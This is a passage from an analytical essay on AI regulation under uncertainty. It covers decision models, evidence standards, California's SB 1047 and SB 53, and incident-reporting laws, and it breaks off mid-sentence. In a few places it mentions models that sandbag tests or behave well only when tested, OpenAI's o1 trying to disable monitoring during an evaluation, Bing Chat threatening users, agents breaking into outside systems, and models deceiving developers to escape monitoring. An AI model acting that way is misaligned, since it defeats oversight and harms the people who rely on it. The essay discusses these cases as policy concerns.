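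The second half of Collingridge's dilemma looks much weaker here than it does for cars, because an AI model can be withdrawn in an evening. But this was an easy case, since few people can have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days and Anthropic's older models kept working. The first half of the dilemma still applied, because the government knew very little about the model's effects. It had apparently learned of a way around the safeguards. Market Realist's *Why Was 'Fable 5' Banned?* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reply that the demonstration it saw had found only minor software weaknesses, which other public models could also find.

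Even so, the withdrawal had drawbacks. In Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*, the founder of a music company said that losing Fable 5 made him realise it was "almost like a drug". When the model came back, it had a new filter that could block legitimate programming work, according to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*. If hospitals and tax offices had relied on the model for three years, Anthropic could have switched it off just as quickly, but a government would have been much less willing to ask it to. Customers can reduce the disruption by being ready to change suppliers. Another executive told Dawn that large companies no longer buy from just one AI developer, which is what Collingridge would have advised.

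Withdrawing a model also does not undo the harm it has already caused. It does not return a fraud victim's money or teach essay writing to a pupil who never learned it.

### A model that nobody can recall

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download the model and run it. Neither the developer nor a government can then take back the copies. Collingridge expected control to become harder over years, but with these "open-weight" models most of it is lost on the day of release. A government can still prosecute people who misuse a model or regulate companies that run it for others. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can also work, but only at the right chokepoints.

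Open-weight models tend to match the leading closed ones after some months. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that US government testers judged one Chinese open-weight model to be about eight months behind the frontier in May 2026. In July they found another comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. If that gap holds, a government has about six to eight months to watch what people do with a new ability while somebody can still withdraw it. These are overall comparisons, so a particular dangerous ability could spread earlier or later.

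Restricting closed models may also push people towards open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw. Dawn reports that interest in open-weight models grew after the American restrictions. On OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. Most of that period came before the order, so the restrictions cannot explain the whole fall.

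### What a test is worth

A government can sometimes pay for more information before it decides. The value of information is how much learning a fact first improves the expected outcome of the decision. In an invented example, a new AI system has a 0.2 probability of being harmful. Permitting it yields +10 if it is benign and −60 if it is harmful, and restricting it yields 0.

permitting = 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4

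The government should therefore restrict the system, although it is probably benign. Restricting it gives the government 0. If the government could find out for certain whether the system is benign, it would permit it only in that case and get 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average, so perfect information is worth 8.

Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose a test catches 80% of harmful systems and wrongly flags 10% of benign ones, and the government permits any system that passes.

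| System | Test result | Probability | Decision | Contribution |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| Benign | Passes | 0.72 | Permit | +7.2 |
| Benign | Flagged | 0.08 | Restrict | 0 |
| Harmful | Flagged | 0.16 | Restrict | 0 |
| Harmful | Passes | 0.04 | Permit | −2.4 |
| Total | | 1.00 | | +4.8 |

The test is worth 4.8, but this depends heavily on how many harmful systems it catches. If some could detect the test and behave well during it, so that it caught only 40% of all harmful systems, the last contribution would be −7.2 and the test would be worth nothing.

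Now suppose that a benign system would yield 20 instead of 10, and nothing else changes.

| | Benign gain of 10 | Benign gain of 20 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Permit without a test | −4 | +4 |
| Best choice without a test | Restrict: 0 | Permit: +4 |
| Decide with perfect information | 8 | 16 |
| Value of perfect information | 8 | 12 |
| Decide with the test | 4.8 | 12 |
| Value of the test | 4.8 | 8 |

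The best choice without a test has changed from restricting to permitting, although the harm and its probability are the same. An official could estimate the risk perfectly and still make the wrong decision because nobody had measured the benefit.

Information is worth having only if it could change the decision. The test would be a waste of money if the benign gain were more than 120, because the government should then permit the system even after a bad result, or if it were below about 3.3, because the government should then restrict the system even after a good one. The test is worth most, 8.4, when the benign gain is 15, because permitting and restricting are then equally good.

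Testing also takes time. If the system's effects would be spread evenly over ten years and nobody can use it during a one-year test, the government loses a tenth of what it would otherwise get by deciding after the test.

| Benign gain | Best choice without a test | After a one-year test | After a two-year test |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 4 | 10.8 | 9.6 |
| 60 | 36 | 36.7 | 32.6 |

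Even a slow test is better than a ban. But if a system's expected benefit is very large, a two-year test does more harm than good, and the government should permit the system immediately.

Delay can also create risks. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 model only to a few approved partners. OpenAI agreed, but complained that this kind of process keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer networks (Gold, 2026, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*). If attackers already had tools of similar strength, the delay could have made networks less safe.

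### When the decision cannot be undone

A government could also permit the system while testing it, and withdraw it if the result is bad. Whether this is wise depends on whether the government can withdraw the system. The results below assume a benign gain of 20 and a one-year test.

| | Government can withdraw the system | Government cannot withdraw it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Permit now and test meanwhile | 11.2 | 4 |
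| Restrict now and decide after the test | 10.8 | 10.8 |

If the government can withdraw the system later, permitting first is slightly better, because people get a year's use of a system that is worth having on average. If withdrawal is impossible, as with open weights, the test result comes too late to matter, and waiting is better by 6.8. That difference is the option value, which is what the government gains by keeping its choice open until it knows more.

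The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained this in a 1974 paper about whether to build on unspoiled land. A society can build next year on land it leaves alone this year, but it can't easily restore a valley it has dammed. They showed that it should therefore require a larger expected benefit before building, even if it isn't averse to risk. The same is true of the AI system. A government should permit the system if it would never learn any more about it, but should wait if it expects results from a good test next year.

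Option value does not always favour restriction, though. Patients who die while a government waits for evidence about a medical system cannot benefit from it later. And waiting has option value only if somebody is collecting the evidence. Without the test, a year's delay would lose a tenth of the expected benefit.

### Two models of how fast to adopt AI

Economists have applied the same ideas to whole economies and reached different conclusions about how quickly people should adopt AI. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, conclude that adoption should be gradual. In their model, each sector can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back, and the damage is greater if the technology is more capable.

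Society learns about the danger simply as time passes without a disaster. In the paper's numerical example, the probability of a disaster starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. By the paper's formula, the probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40.

A sector should switch when the extra output it would gain now is greater than the expected loss from getting stuck. The expected loss is:

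chance of a disaster at that moment × chance of being unable to switch back × lasting loss

Acemoglu and Lensman set the chance of being unable to switch back at one half, and the damage at between one and five times a sector's output. With the old technology improving by 2% a year, their formula gives these shares of sectors that should have switched:

| Years without a disaster | New technology improves 2.6% a year | New technology improves 3.8% a year |
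|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |

Full adoption takes about 40 years in the first case and almost 60 in the second. The less harmful sectors adopt the technology first, and adoption speeds up as confidence grows. The better technology spreads more slowly partly because its disasters are also worse, and partly because faster growth puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a few years' delay loses a smaller part of it. This result depends on the damage being larger than the output the technology produces. Where the damage is smaller, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

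Unregulated companies would adopt the technology too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or letting low-risk sectors adopt freely while high-risk ones wait until it has a longer record of safety. They warn that their conclusions depend on their assumptions. Nobody has measured the damage or the chance that a sector will be unable to stop using the technology, so the figure of 40 to 60 years is only an illustration.

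The economist Joshua Gans changed the assumption about learning in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). In his model, a government finds out whether AI is harmful by letting people use it. The model has two periods, and the chance of discovering a harm in the first equals the share of possible uses in which people adopt AI. If people adopt it for every possible use, the government will know the truth by the second period.

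Suppose the invented system's yields of +10 and −60 now apply to each of two periods, and the second period counts at 90% of its value because it comes later. Permitting the system loses 4 on average in the first period. If it proves harmful, the government withdraws it, and if not, people gain 10 in the second period.

−4 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = +3.2

A government should therefore permit a system that it expects to do more harm than good, because it will learn enough to make up for the loss. In general, Gans's model favours full adoption if the probability of harm is below

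(1 + δ) × b ÷ (d + δ × b)

where b is the benefit, d the damage before subtracting the benefit, and δ the weight on the second period. (The 2024 manuscript prints a minus sign in the second bracket, which does not follow from its own equation for expected value.) With b = 10, d = 70 and δ = 0.9, the limit is 24%. If the government could learn nothing, it would be 14%.

If the government cannot withdraw the system, it should restrict it, because permitting the system everywhere loses 4 in the first period and another 3.6 in the second. If the probability of harm were 15% instead of 20%, the government would do best to permit a little under half of uses, accepting some permanent damage there because of what people would learn.

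Gans compares a government that cannot learn with governments that can. A government is "optimistic" here if it expects, on current evidence, that AI will do more good than harm.

| How the government learns | It can reverse adoption | It cannot reverse adoption |
|---|---|---|
| By letting people use AI | Adopt faster | Slower if optimistic, faster if mildly pessimistic |
| In laboratories, as time passes | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

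The two models differ mostly because of what they assume about learning. A government can safely wait for knowledge that arrives whether or not anyone uses AI, but it learns nothing by waiting if knowledge comes only from use. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that they made learning independent of adoption for simplicity, and that society might learn more by trying a technology in a few sectors.

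Each assumption fits some harms better than others. AISI discovered that models could break into simulated networks without anyone having to attack a real one. But *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's argument, says that the effects of misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers are hard to assess without real use. Learning from use is a terrible method for disasters, because people may discover the danger only when the disaster happens. A government could reasonably hold back a model until it has passed security tests while letting schools start using one that has.

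Gans probably overestimates how easy it is to learn from use. After several years of mass use, researchers still do not know whether chatbots help or harm children's learning. In the invented example, permitting the system in order to learn is worthwhile only if the first period has at least a 70% chance of exposing a harm. Many of the harms that incident databases miss would have a far lower chance of being exposed. A government that uses this argument for fast adoption should therefore make sure somebody is measuring the effects.

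Learning about AI's effects may also not require fast adoption. A randomised trial like the one in the Kenyan clinics can provide more evidence than millions of unrecorded uses, while exposing far fewer people to harm.

### The precautionary principle

All these calculations need probabilities. The precautionary principle, which comes mainly from environmental law, is meant for situations where people can't agree on them. Under its weak form, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible harm.

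Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that the precautionary principle already applies to AI under international law. Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction, but generally accept that the probability is above zero. Druzin and colleagues conclude that states have a duty to reduce the risk, because human rights law obliges them to protect life. They accept that lawyers still dispute exactly what the principle requires.

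The strong form puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. An open letter of March 2023 came close to this by calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and for rules to ensure that future systems were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories included Acemoglu and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, but no noticeable pause followed, according to a guest feature in Business & Finance.

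Critics of the weak form object that it gives hardly any guidance. A government that follows it can't ignore the invented system just because nobody has proved it harmful, but still doesn't know whether to ban the system, test it or print a warning on it. Defenders can reply that the weak form was meant only to defeat one bad argument, that governments must do nothing until they have proof. People do make that argument, so the weak form is useful, but a government needs some other method to choose among actions.

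The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids everything, because restrictions can also cause serious harm. A government would have to prove that a ban on medical AI was safe before imposing it, and it couldn't. The best reply is to apply the strong form only to catastrophes from which a society could not recover, and Sunstein has defended such a narrower principle. This works well when only one option could lead to such a catastrophe. If someone plausibly claims that AI could prevent one as well as cause one, the government must again compare probabilities.

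### Expected value

Expected-value analysis, the method used in the invented example, means multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability, adding up the results and choosing the option with the highest total. It treats harms and benefits alike, and anyone who disagrees with the result can see which number to dispute.

The numbers may be little more than guesses, like the estimates of extinction risk that Narayanan and Kapoor criticise, but an official often does not need an exact figure. With a benign gain of 10, permitting the invented system is right if the probability of harm is below 14%. With a gain of 20, the limit rises to 25%. If everyone's estimate is on the same side of the limit, they can agree on the decision without agreeing on the probability.

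This reply is less convincing for tiny probabilities of enormous harm. A one-in-a-million chance of losing a billion units is an expected loss of 1,000, which would outweigh everything else in the example. Few people could say whether such a probability is one in a million or one in a billion, but at one in a billion the expected loss would be only 1. A government could ignore all probabilities below some level, but it would have no good reason to choose one level over another. Very large possible benefits create the same difficulty.

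### Choosing for a range of probabilities

A government can also accept that it has no single probability and look for a choice that does reasonably well across a range of them. Planners who deal with climate change and infrastructure already do this. *Control in Crisis*, in Issues in Science and Technology, briefly mentions their approach, which is called "decision-making under deep uncertainty". The table applies it to the invented system, with a benign gain of 10 and no loss from delay.

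| Probability that the system is harmful | Permit | Restrict | Test first |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 6.5 | 0 | 8.0 |
| 20% | −4 | 0 | 4.8 |
| 40% | −18 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 60% | −32 | 0 | −3.6 |

Testing is the best option at any probability from about 2% to 43%. An optimist who says 5% and a pessimist who says 40% would disagree about whether to permit the system without a test, but both should want the test.

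The method becomes harder to use if the range extends to 60%, because no option is then best throughout. One rule is to choose the option with the best worst case. This favours restricting, which never yields less than 0. Another is to minimise the largest possible regret, where regret is the difference between what a government gets and what it could have got from the best option. The largest regret is 8.0 for restricting (if the true probability is 5%), 3.6 for testing and 32 for permitting, so this rule favours testing.

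The best objection to robust choice is that whoever sets the range can decide the result. Someone who wants a ban can insist on including 60%, and under the worst-case rule the rest of the table will not affect the result. Expected-value analysis has a similar weakness, since a person can choose a single probability to suit the conclusion. A range at least makes it easier to see what the argument is about. In this case, the optimist and the pessimist can set aside most of their disagreement and look for evidence on whether the probability could be above 43%.

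## How much evidence a rule should need

People who agree to look for more evidence about an AI system may still disagree about how much would justify a rule. Some politicians and investors think governments should write no new rules for AI until someone has shown that it causes harm that existing laws do not address.

Casado (2024), in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, argued that governments should "only depart from the existing regulatory regime" once they understand AI's marginal risks. Casado is a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Many of his allies were fighting SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that aimed to prevent catastrophes caused by the largest AI models. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, told the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, in a letter that she supported rules against "demonstrable risks to public safety"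 but that much of the bill had no "sound evidentiary basis" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from a coalition of industry groups, called the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had used such a model to cause mass casualties.

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every rule has costs. Companies spend time complying with it, and some useful products may never reach the market.
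2. There is no limit to the harms that people can imagine. If a plausible story were enough, a government could justify almost any rule.
3. Only evidence of actual harm can reliably separate real dangers from imagined ones.
4. Existing laws already cover most of what people do with AI. Fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster uses a chatbot.
5. A government should therefore wait for a demonstrated harm before it makes a new rule.

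Some history supports the second premise. Casado wrote in December 2024 that many people had thought OpenAI's GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, and that far more powerful models had since been in use for years with little effect on security. But some warnings have come true since then. Break-ins at outside organisations by AI agents were still a hypothetical danger when he wrote, and by the summer of 2026 they had happened several times.

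The third premise is the weakest. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage. During the debate over SB 1047, Transformer observed that people hope never to have evidence of an AI catastrophe, because that would require one to happen.

A defender of the strict view can reply that good research would be enough evidence, even without a disaster. Casado himself asks for thorough research on marginal risk. In that case, much depends on what a government should conclude when the research hasn't found anything.

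### When missing evidence counts

If researchers would almost certainly have found a harm, and they haven't, it probably doesn't exist. If they would probably have missed it, their failure to find it proves very little. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that AI causes some harm, and that researchers never report a harm that isn't there. If the research had a 90% chance of detecting the harm but found nothing, the official's estimate should fall to:

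(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) = 9%

If the research had only a 10% chance of detecting it, the estimate should fall only to 47%.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that many of AI's harms are likely to go undetected. Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot, Bing Chat, that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Other harms are hard to measure. Developers can easily train a model not to insult an ethnic group, but the model may still associate that group with worse things in ways that are much harder to spot.

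Unprecedented harms leave no evidence until they happen. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think these successes made it easier to neglect engineers' warnings. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety, because a shuttle with a 28% chance of disaster on every launch would still survive nine in a row about one time in 20.

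Researchers also tend to study what they know and what somebody will fund. Most AI researchers come from a few countries, and may not think to test a model for caste prejudice. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, cites a study which found that 88% of AI faculty at a handful of prestigious universities had at some point taken money from, or worked for, a large technology company.

However, some biases exaggerate harm, such as journalists' preference for alarming stories. Hiscott mentions a cynical theory that AI companies overstate the dangers so that regulators will rely on them for advice. Some benefits are also hard to detect. So Casper and colleagues have a good argument that a high standard of evidence neglects slow, private and unprecedented harms, but it does not show that AI does more harm overall than the evidence suggests.

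### Tobacco and oil

Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies also used to say that governments needed more evidence. To show the resemblance, Casper and colleagues print three similar-sounding, unsigned quotations and ask readers to guess the sources: a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about smoking in 1965, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and a letter about SB 1047 by Lofgren and other members of Congress.

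But the same words can be reasonable in one case and not in another. By 1965, the evidence the doctor was asking for already existed. *The California Report* describes how studies in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, and how the US Surgeon General confirmed the link in 1964. The companies' own research supported this, but they emphasised doubt in public. Lofgren's own letter to Wiener contains almost the same sentence as the letter about SB 1047, where it refers to models that anyone can download. She may have been wrong, but she cited the evidence available, a federal report that had just recommended monitoring such models instead of restricting them.

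The comparison with tobacco also fails for catastrophes. Cigarettes had already killed many people, and anyone with the right records could count them. In 2024 there was no sign that an AI-assisted biological attack had taken place, so no company could have been hiding victims of one. The comparison works better for harms that may already be happening, such as bad replies to suicidal users, because the companies hold the records.

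Fossil fuels are a closer match to AI because much of their harm was still to come when the industry was warned about it. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute warned of melting ice caps and rising seas. According to *The California Report*, Exxon's researchers later modelled future warming with 63 to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. But independent scientists could check the physics behind these forecasts, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor point out that estimates of the risk of losing control of AI have no such theory behind them.

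AI companies have also behaved differently from oil and tobacco companies so far. Several of their leaders often talk about the dangers, and *The California Report* explicitly declines to attribute the oil and tobacco companies' motives to them. Judging by the public comments on federal AI proceedings, businesses also don't seem to submit large numbers of studies to regulators. Tobacco and oil are famous cases because the warnings were right. We would also have to count the warnings that were wrong to find out how often it is a mistake to demand more evidence.

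One lesson from both industries does apply to AI: a company can profit from keeping evidence scarce. This is a good reason to make AI companies disclose what they know, but it isn't evidence that they are hiding a disaster.

### A broader idea of evidence

Many researchers hold a position between the two. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues proposed a "high evidentiary standard" for risks only where the policy was "highly committal", which leaves room for lighter rules on weaker evidence.

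Casper and colleagues object that the proposal's milestones, such as a list of AI's risks, are so vague that existing work may already meet them. They also complain that five of the 17 had business ties that the article did not mention, including a post as vice president of AI research at Meta. The group disclosed several of these ties in a later version. Business ties are a reason to check an argument carefully, but they don't refute it. Casado admitted his own at a conference, saying of the AI policy debate that "I should be a voice, but I should not drive the conversation", according to Fortune (2024).

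Bommasani's group also wanted a plan that matches possible discoveries to policies in advance. Transformer compares this to "if-then commitments". For example, a developer might have to promise that if its model can replace an expert adviser on biological weapons, it will release the model only with safeguards that reliably stop a determined user from getting that advice. People who disagree about whether such a model will ever exist can still agree on what to do if it does. But somebody has to notice when the condition is met, and a model that sandbags on tests might never trigger the safeguards.

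Bommasani was later a lead writer of *The California Report*, published in June 2025, which accepts many kinds of evidence. Medicine can insist on randomised trials because its methods are mature, but the science of testing AI is immature, so the report also counts simulations, historical comparisons and tests in which researchers try to provoke bad behaviour. In one such test, researchers gave OpenAI's o1 model information suggesting that someone was monitoring it and would shut it down for pursuing its goal. The model tried to disable the monitoring in 5% of cases. This proves that a model can behave that way, but not that it often would in ordinary use.

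The early internet is one of the report's historical examples. Researchers were already warning about weak computer security in the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant only to count the machines on the network, and within a day it disrupted or infected 5 to 10% of them. By the time the internet became commercial, its weaknesses were very hard to remove.

A broad standard is dangerous because almost anything can pass it. Someone who opposes early rules could argue that strict security requirements in the 1970s might have stopped the internet from growing, and we can't tell from history whether they or the supporters of early rules are right. A government should therefore ask how well each kind of evidence has predicted events before. Exxon's climate models have a good record of prediction, which forecasts of AI's effect on growth don't yet have.

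### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The dispute had its clearest practical effect in California. The bill SB 1047 would have applied to AI models that took a great deal of money and computing power to develop. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

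Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave three main reasons for vetoing the bill. It covered only the largest models, which could give people a "false sense of security" because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. Its rules applied whether or not anyone was using a model for something risky. And it was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do.

Only the last of these is about evidence, and Newsom did not take the strict view. He wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. His own worry about smaller models concerned a harm that nobody had yet seen. Senator Scott Wiener's office replied that Newsom had called the risks urgent in his message while urging caution, and it rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis.

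Newsom asked three academics to study the question, and their work became *The California Report*. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, a narrower bill from Wiener. The table draws on the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* and on an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed, 2024) | SB 53 (signed, 2025) |
|---|---|---|
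| Before training a model | Safety protocol and a way to shut the model down | No equivalent duty |
| Releasing a model | Illegal if it poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Legal, but the developer must publish a summary of the risks |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of computing power, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 also makes developers report serious safety incidents and protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks.

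The evidence of danger grew between the two bills. *The California Report* notes, for example, that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists. If lawmakers had gone by the evidence alone, the second bill would presumably have been stricter than the first.

One explanation is that a law that mostly requires disclosure needs less evidence than one that can stop a release, so California could pass it sooner. Another is political, as in the headline of KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. The industry was divided, and Anthropic supported the bill while several trade groups opposed it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

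Both explanations are probably partly true. *The California Report* recommended "trust but verify", and argued from the history of oil and tobacco that outsiders should check companies' claims about safety. In July 2025 an Assembly committee added annual audits from 2030 for that purpose, but the final law has none. According to the California Legislature, late amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made confidential the risk assessments that companies make of models they use internally. The report's evidence gave no reason for those changes. Its three leaders nevertheless welcomed the law as a move towards their principles, in a statement quoted in the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

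SB 53 also has a size threshold. It covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, so Newsom's complaint about a false sense of security applies to the law he signed. Casper and colleagues defend such thresholds on the grounds that a company wrongly included in a disclosure law only has to do some unnecessary paperwork. That is a good argument about companies the law includes by mistake, but it doesn't address dangerous small models that the law leaves out.

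### A standard that depends on the rule

Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do from rules about how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is the first kind, and a required nutrition label is the second. They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a reason to delay a ban. But they think it is a reason to hurry with rules whose main purpose is to make risks and effects visible, such as requirements for registration, risk assessments and incident reports. A government that waits for evidence before requiring reports may never get that evidence.

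A simple calculation supports requiring more evidence for some rules than for others. Suppose AI might cause a harm of 1,000 units, and a government is considering three rules. Each is better than no rule if the probability of the harm, multiplied by the amount of harm the rule would prevent, is greater than the rule's cost. All the figures are invented.

| Rule | Cost | Harm prevented if the danger is real | Better than no rule above | Best of the three |
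|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Compulsory reporting | 2 | 50 | 4% | 4% to 11% |
| Compulsory safeguards | 50 | 500 | 10% | 11% to 70% |
| Ban | 400 | 1,000 | 40% | Above 70% |

If the probability of danger is 5%, a reporting rule is worth having, but a ban would be a serious mistake. At 50%, a ban is 100 units better than no rule, but the safeguards are 200 units better. A government that wants a ban therefore needs evidence of the danger and evidence that lighter rules would not be enough.

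A low cost alone does not justify a rule. Reports prevent harm mainly by improving later decisions, a benefit called their value of information. If nobody read the reports and they prevented only 1 unit of harm, requiring them would be a waste even if the danger were certain.

The calculation also doesn't remove the strict side's worry about imagined harms. If someone claims that the harm would be 100,000 units instead of 1,000, and the loss from a ban is still 400, the ban is better than no rule at any probability above 0.4%. A government should therefore demand evidence of the harm's severity and how it would come about, as well as its probability, before imposing a heavy rule. It can ask for less evidence if the rule is temporary, because a three-week restriction causes a much smaller loss than a permanent one.

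### What light rules can cost

Casper and colleagues call the burden of registering a model practically negligible, and for the largest companies it probably is. If SB 53 cost a company a hypothetical $1 million a year, that would be 0.2% of revenue for a company with $500 million, the level above which the law's fuller duties apply, but 20% for a start-up with $5 million. A revenue threshold solves most of this problem, though slightly different forms in 50 states could still create a lot of work.

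Badly designed reporting rules can also discourage companies from looking for danger. Casper and colleagues quote legal guidance that warns companies that an engineer's email about a possible fault can help the other side in a lawsuit. If a government required companies to report only the dangers they knew about, the legally safest course would be to know about as few as possible. The rule should therefore require companies to run tests as well as report the results.

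Some companies fear that reporting will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that if it does, the information will have persuaded people, which is what evidence-based policy means. They are mostly right, but people can also misread information. For example, the company that looks hardest for incidents may report the most and so appear the most dangerous.

A more serious objection is that a light rule can take the place of a stronger one. In 1966 the US began to require a one-line warning on cigarette packets that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". *The California Report* says that the companies had lobbied for this instead of a stronger warning, and that weak federal rules overrode states' attempts to do more. South Dakota had considered a skull and crossbones. SB 53 likewise stops California's cities and counties from making their own rules about the most advanced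 models, according to the California Legislature. Legislators may also feel that they have dealt with AI and move on.

How much this matters depends on what would have happened otherwise. Newsom had already vetoed the stronger bill, so without SB 53 California would probably have had no such law in 2025. A legislature can reduce the danger by making a light rule a minimum that other laws may exceed, or by specifying in advance what evidence would trigger stricter duties.

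### The same standard for benefits

People who demand strong evidence of harm often accept much weaker evidence of benefit. Casado asks for thorough research on marginal risk, but in the same article he writes that AI "appears to be tremendously safe", that cars now drive more safely than people and that computers diagnose better than doctors. He cites no study for these claims, yet suggests that the best policy might be to "invest aggressively in AI". By his own standard, he should show what AI adds to the care that patients already get. The Kenyan trial was designed to measure this, but its results were inconclusive.

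Claims about the harm regulation would do are also predictions. Lofgren warned that if developers had to be able to shut down their models, nobody would want to build a business on them. She also worried more broadly that companies would leave California, and her one supporting example was Meta's decision not to release some models in Europe. She may have been right, but the damage she predicted was as hypothetical as the disasters she thought the bill should not address. Carmakers once opposed compulsory seat belts, and *The California Report* finds that the belts did not make American cars uncompetitive or unaffordable.

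SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), opens with the claim that AI "has the potential to catalyze" advances in medicine, wildfire prevention and climate science. The law also sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a publicly funded computing cluster for AI research, without anyone having to demonstrate those advances first. Lofgren, too, supported CalCompute in the letter criticising SB 1047 for its lack of evidence.

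This was not necessarily a double standard. Under the version of the bill that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July 2025, the group had to report on the likely costs by January 2027, and CalCompute could not operate until the legislature voted to fund it. The hope that a computing cluster would be useful is enough to justify paying for a plan. When legislators vote on the cluster itself, they should ask for more evidence, including what researchers would do with it that they could not do on the computers they already have.

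Whether deregulation needs evidence depends on why regulation does. Casado applies his standard to departures from the existing regime, so repealing a safety law would need evidence too. Someone who instead puts the burden of proof on whoever restricts freedom could repeal the law without evidence that people would benefit, but would still need evidence for a subsidy, because taxpayers don't choose whether to pay for it.

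## Laws that collect evidence, and how to tell whether they work

A government that lacks evidence about AI can order companies to supply some of it. The European Union (EU), California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that do this.

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has two relevant sets of duties. One covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, and AI that keeps a medical device safe. The other covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable ones. The American laws cover only developers of the most advanced models.

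| Law | What it makes visible | To whom | From | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office | August 2025 | Systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ calculations in training |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | How a system performs after it goes on sale | The company itself, and authorities on request | In effect, December 2027 or August 2028 | High-risk systems |
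| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | National authorities or the AI Office | In effect, December 2027 or August 2028 | High-risk systems |
| California's SB 53 | Safety plans and risk summaries; critical safety incidents | The public; the state's emergency services office | January 2026 | 10²⁶ calculations, with fuller duties above $500 million in revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety plans; critical safety incidents | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | January 2027 | 10²⁶ calculations, with fuller duties above $500 million in revenue |
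| Illinois's SB 315 | Developers' safety practices, through audits | Auditors | 2028 | Developers of the most advanced models |

California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours. Some of the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 took months to become public, much longer than any of these deadlines.

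But California's law could easily fail to cover an agent that breaks into another company's computers and injures nobody. The law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is injured. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and shows that a catastrophe has become materially more likely.

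### What none of the laws reveals

California defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. If fraudsters used a model to take $5,000 from each of more than 200,000 people, the losses would exceed $1 billion, but no single incident would come close to the threshold.

The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader and includes one person's death, serious harm to someone's health, and violations of fundamental rights. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that it leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. Companies must report to different parts of the EU system, and nobody is required to combine or publish the reports.

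All four laws will miss at least three kinds of harm:

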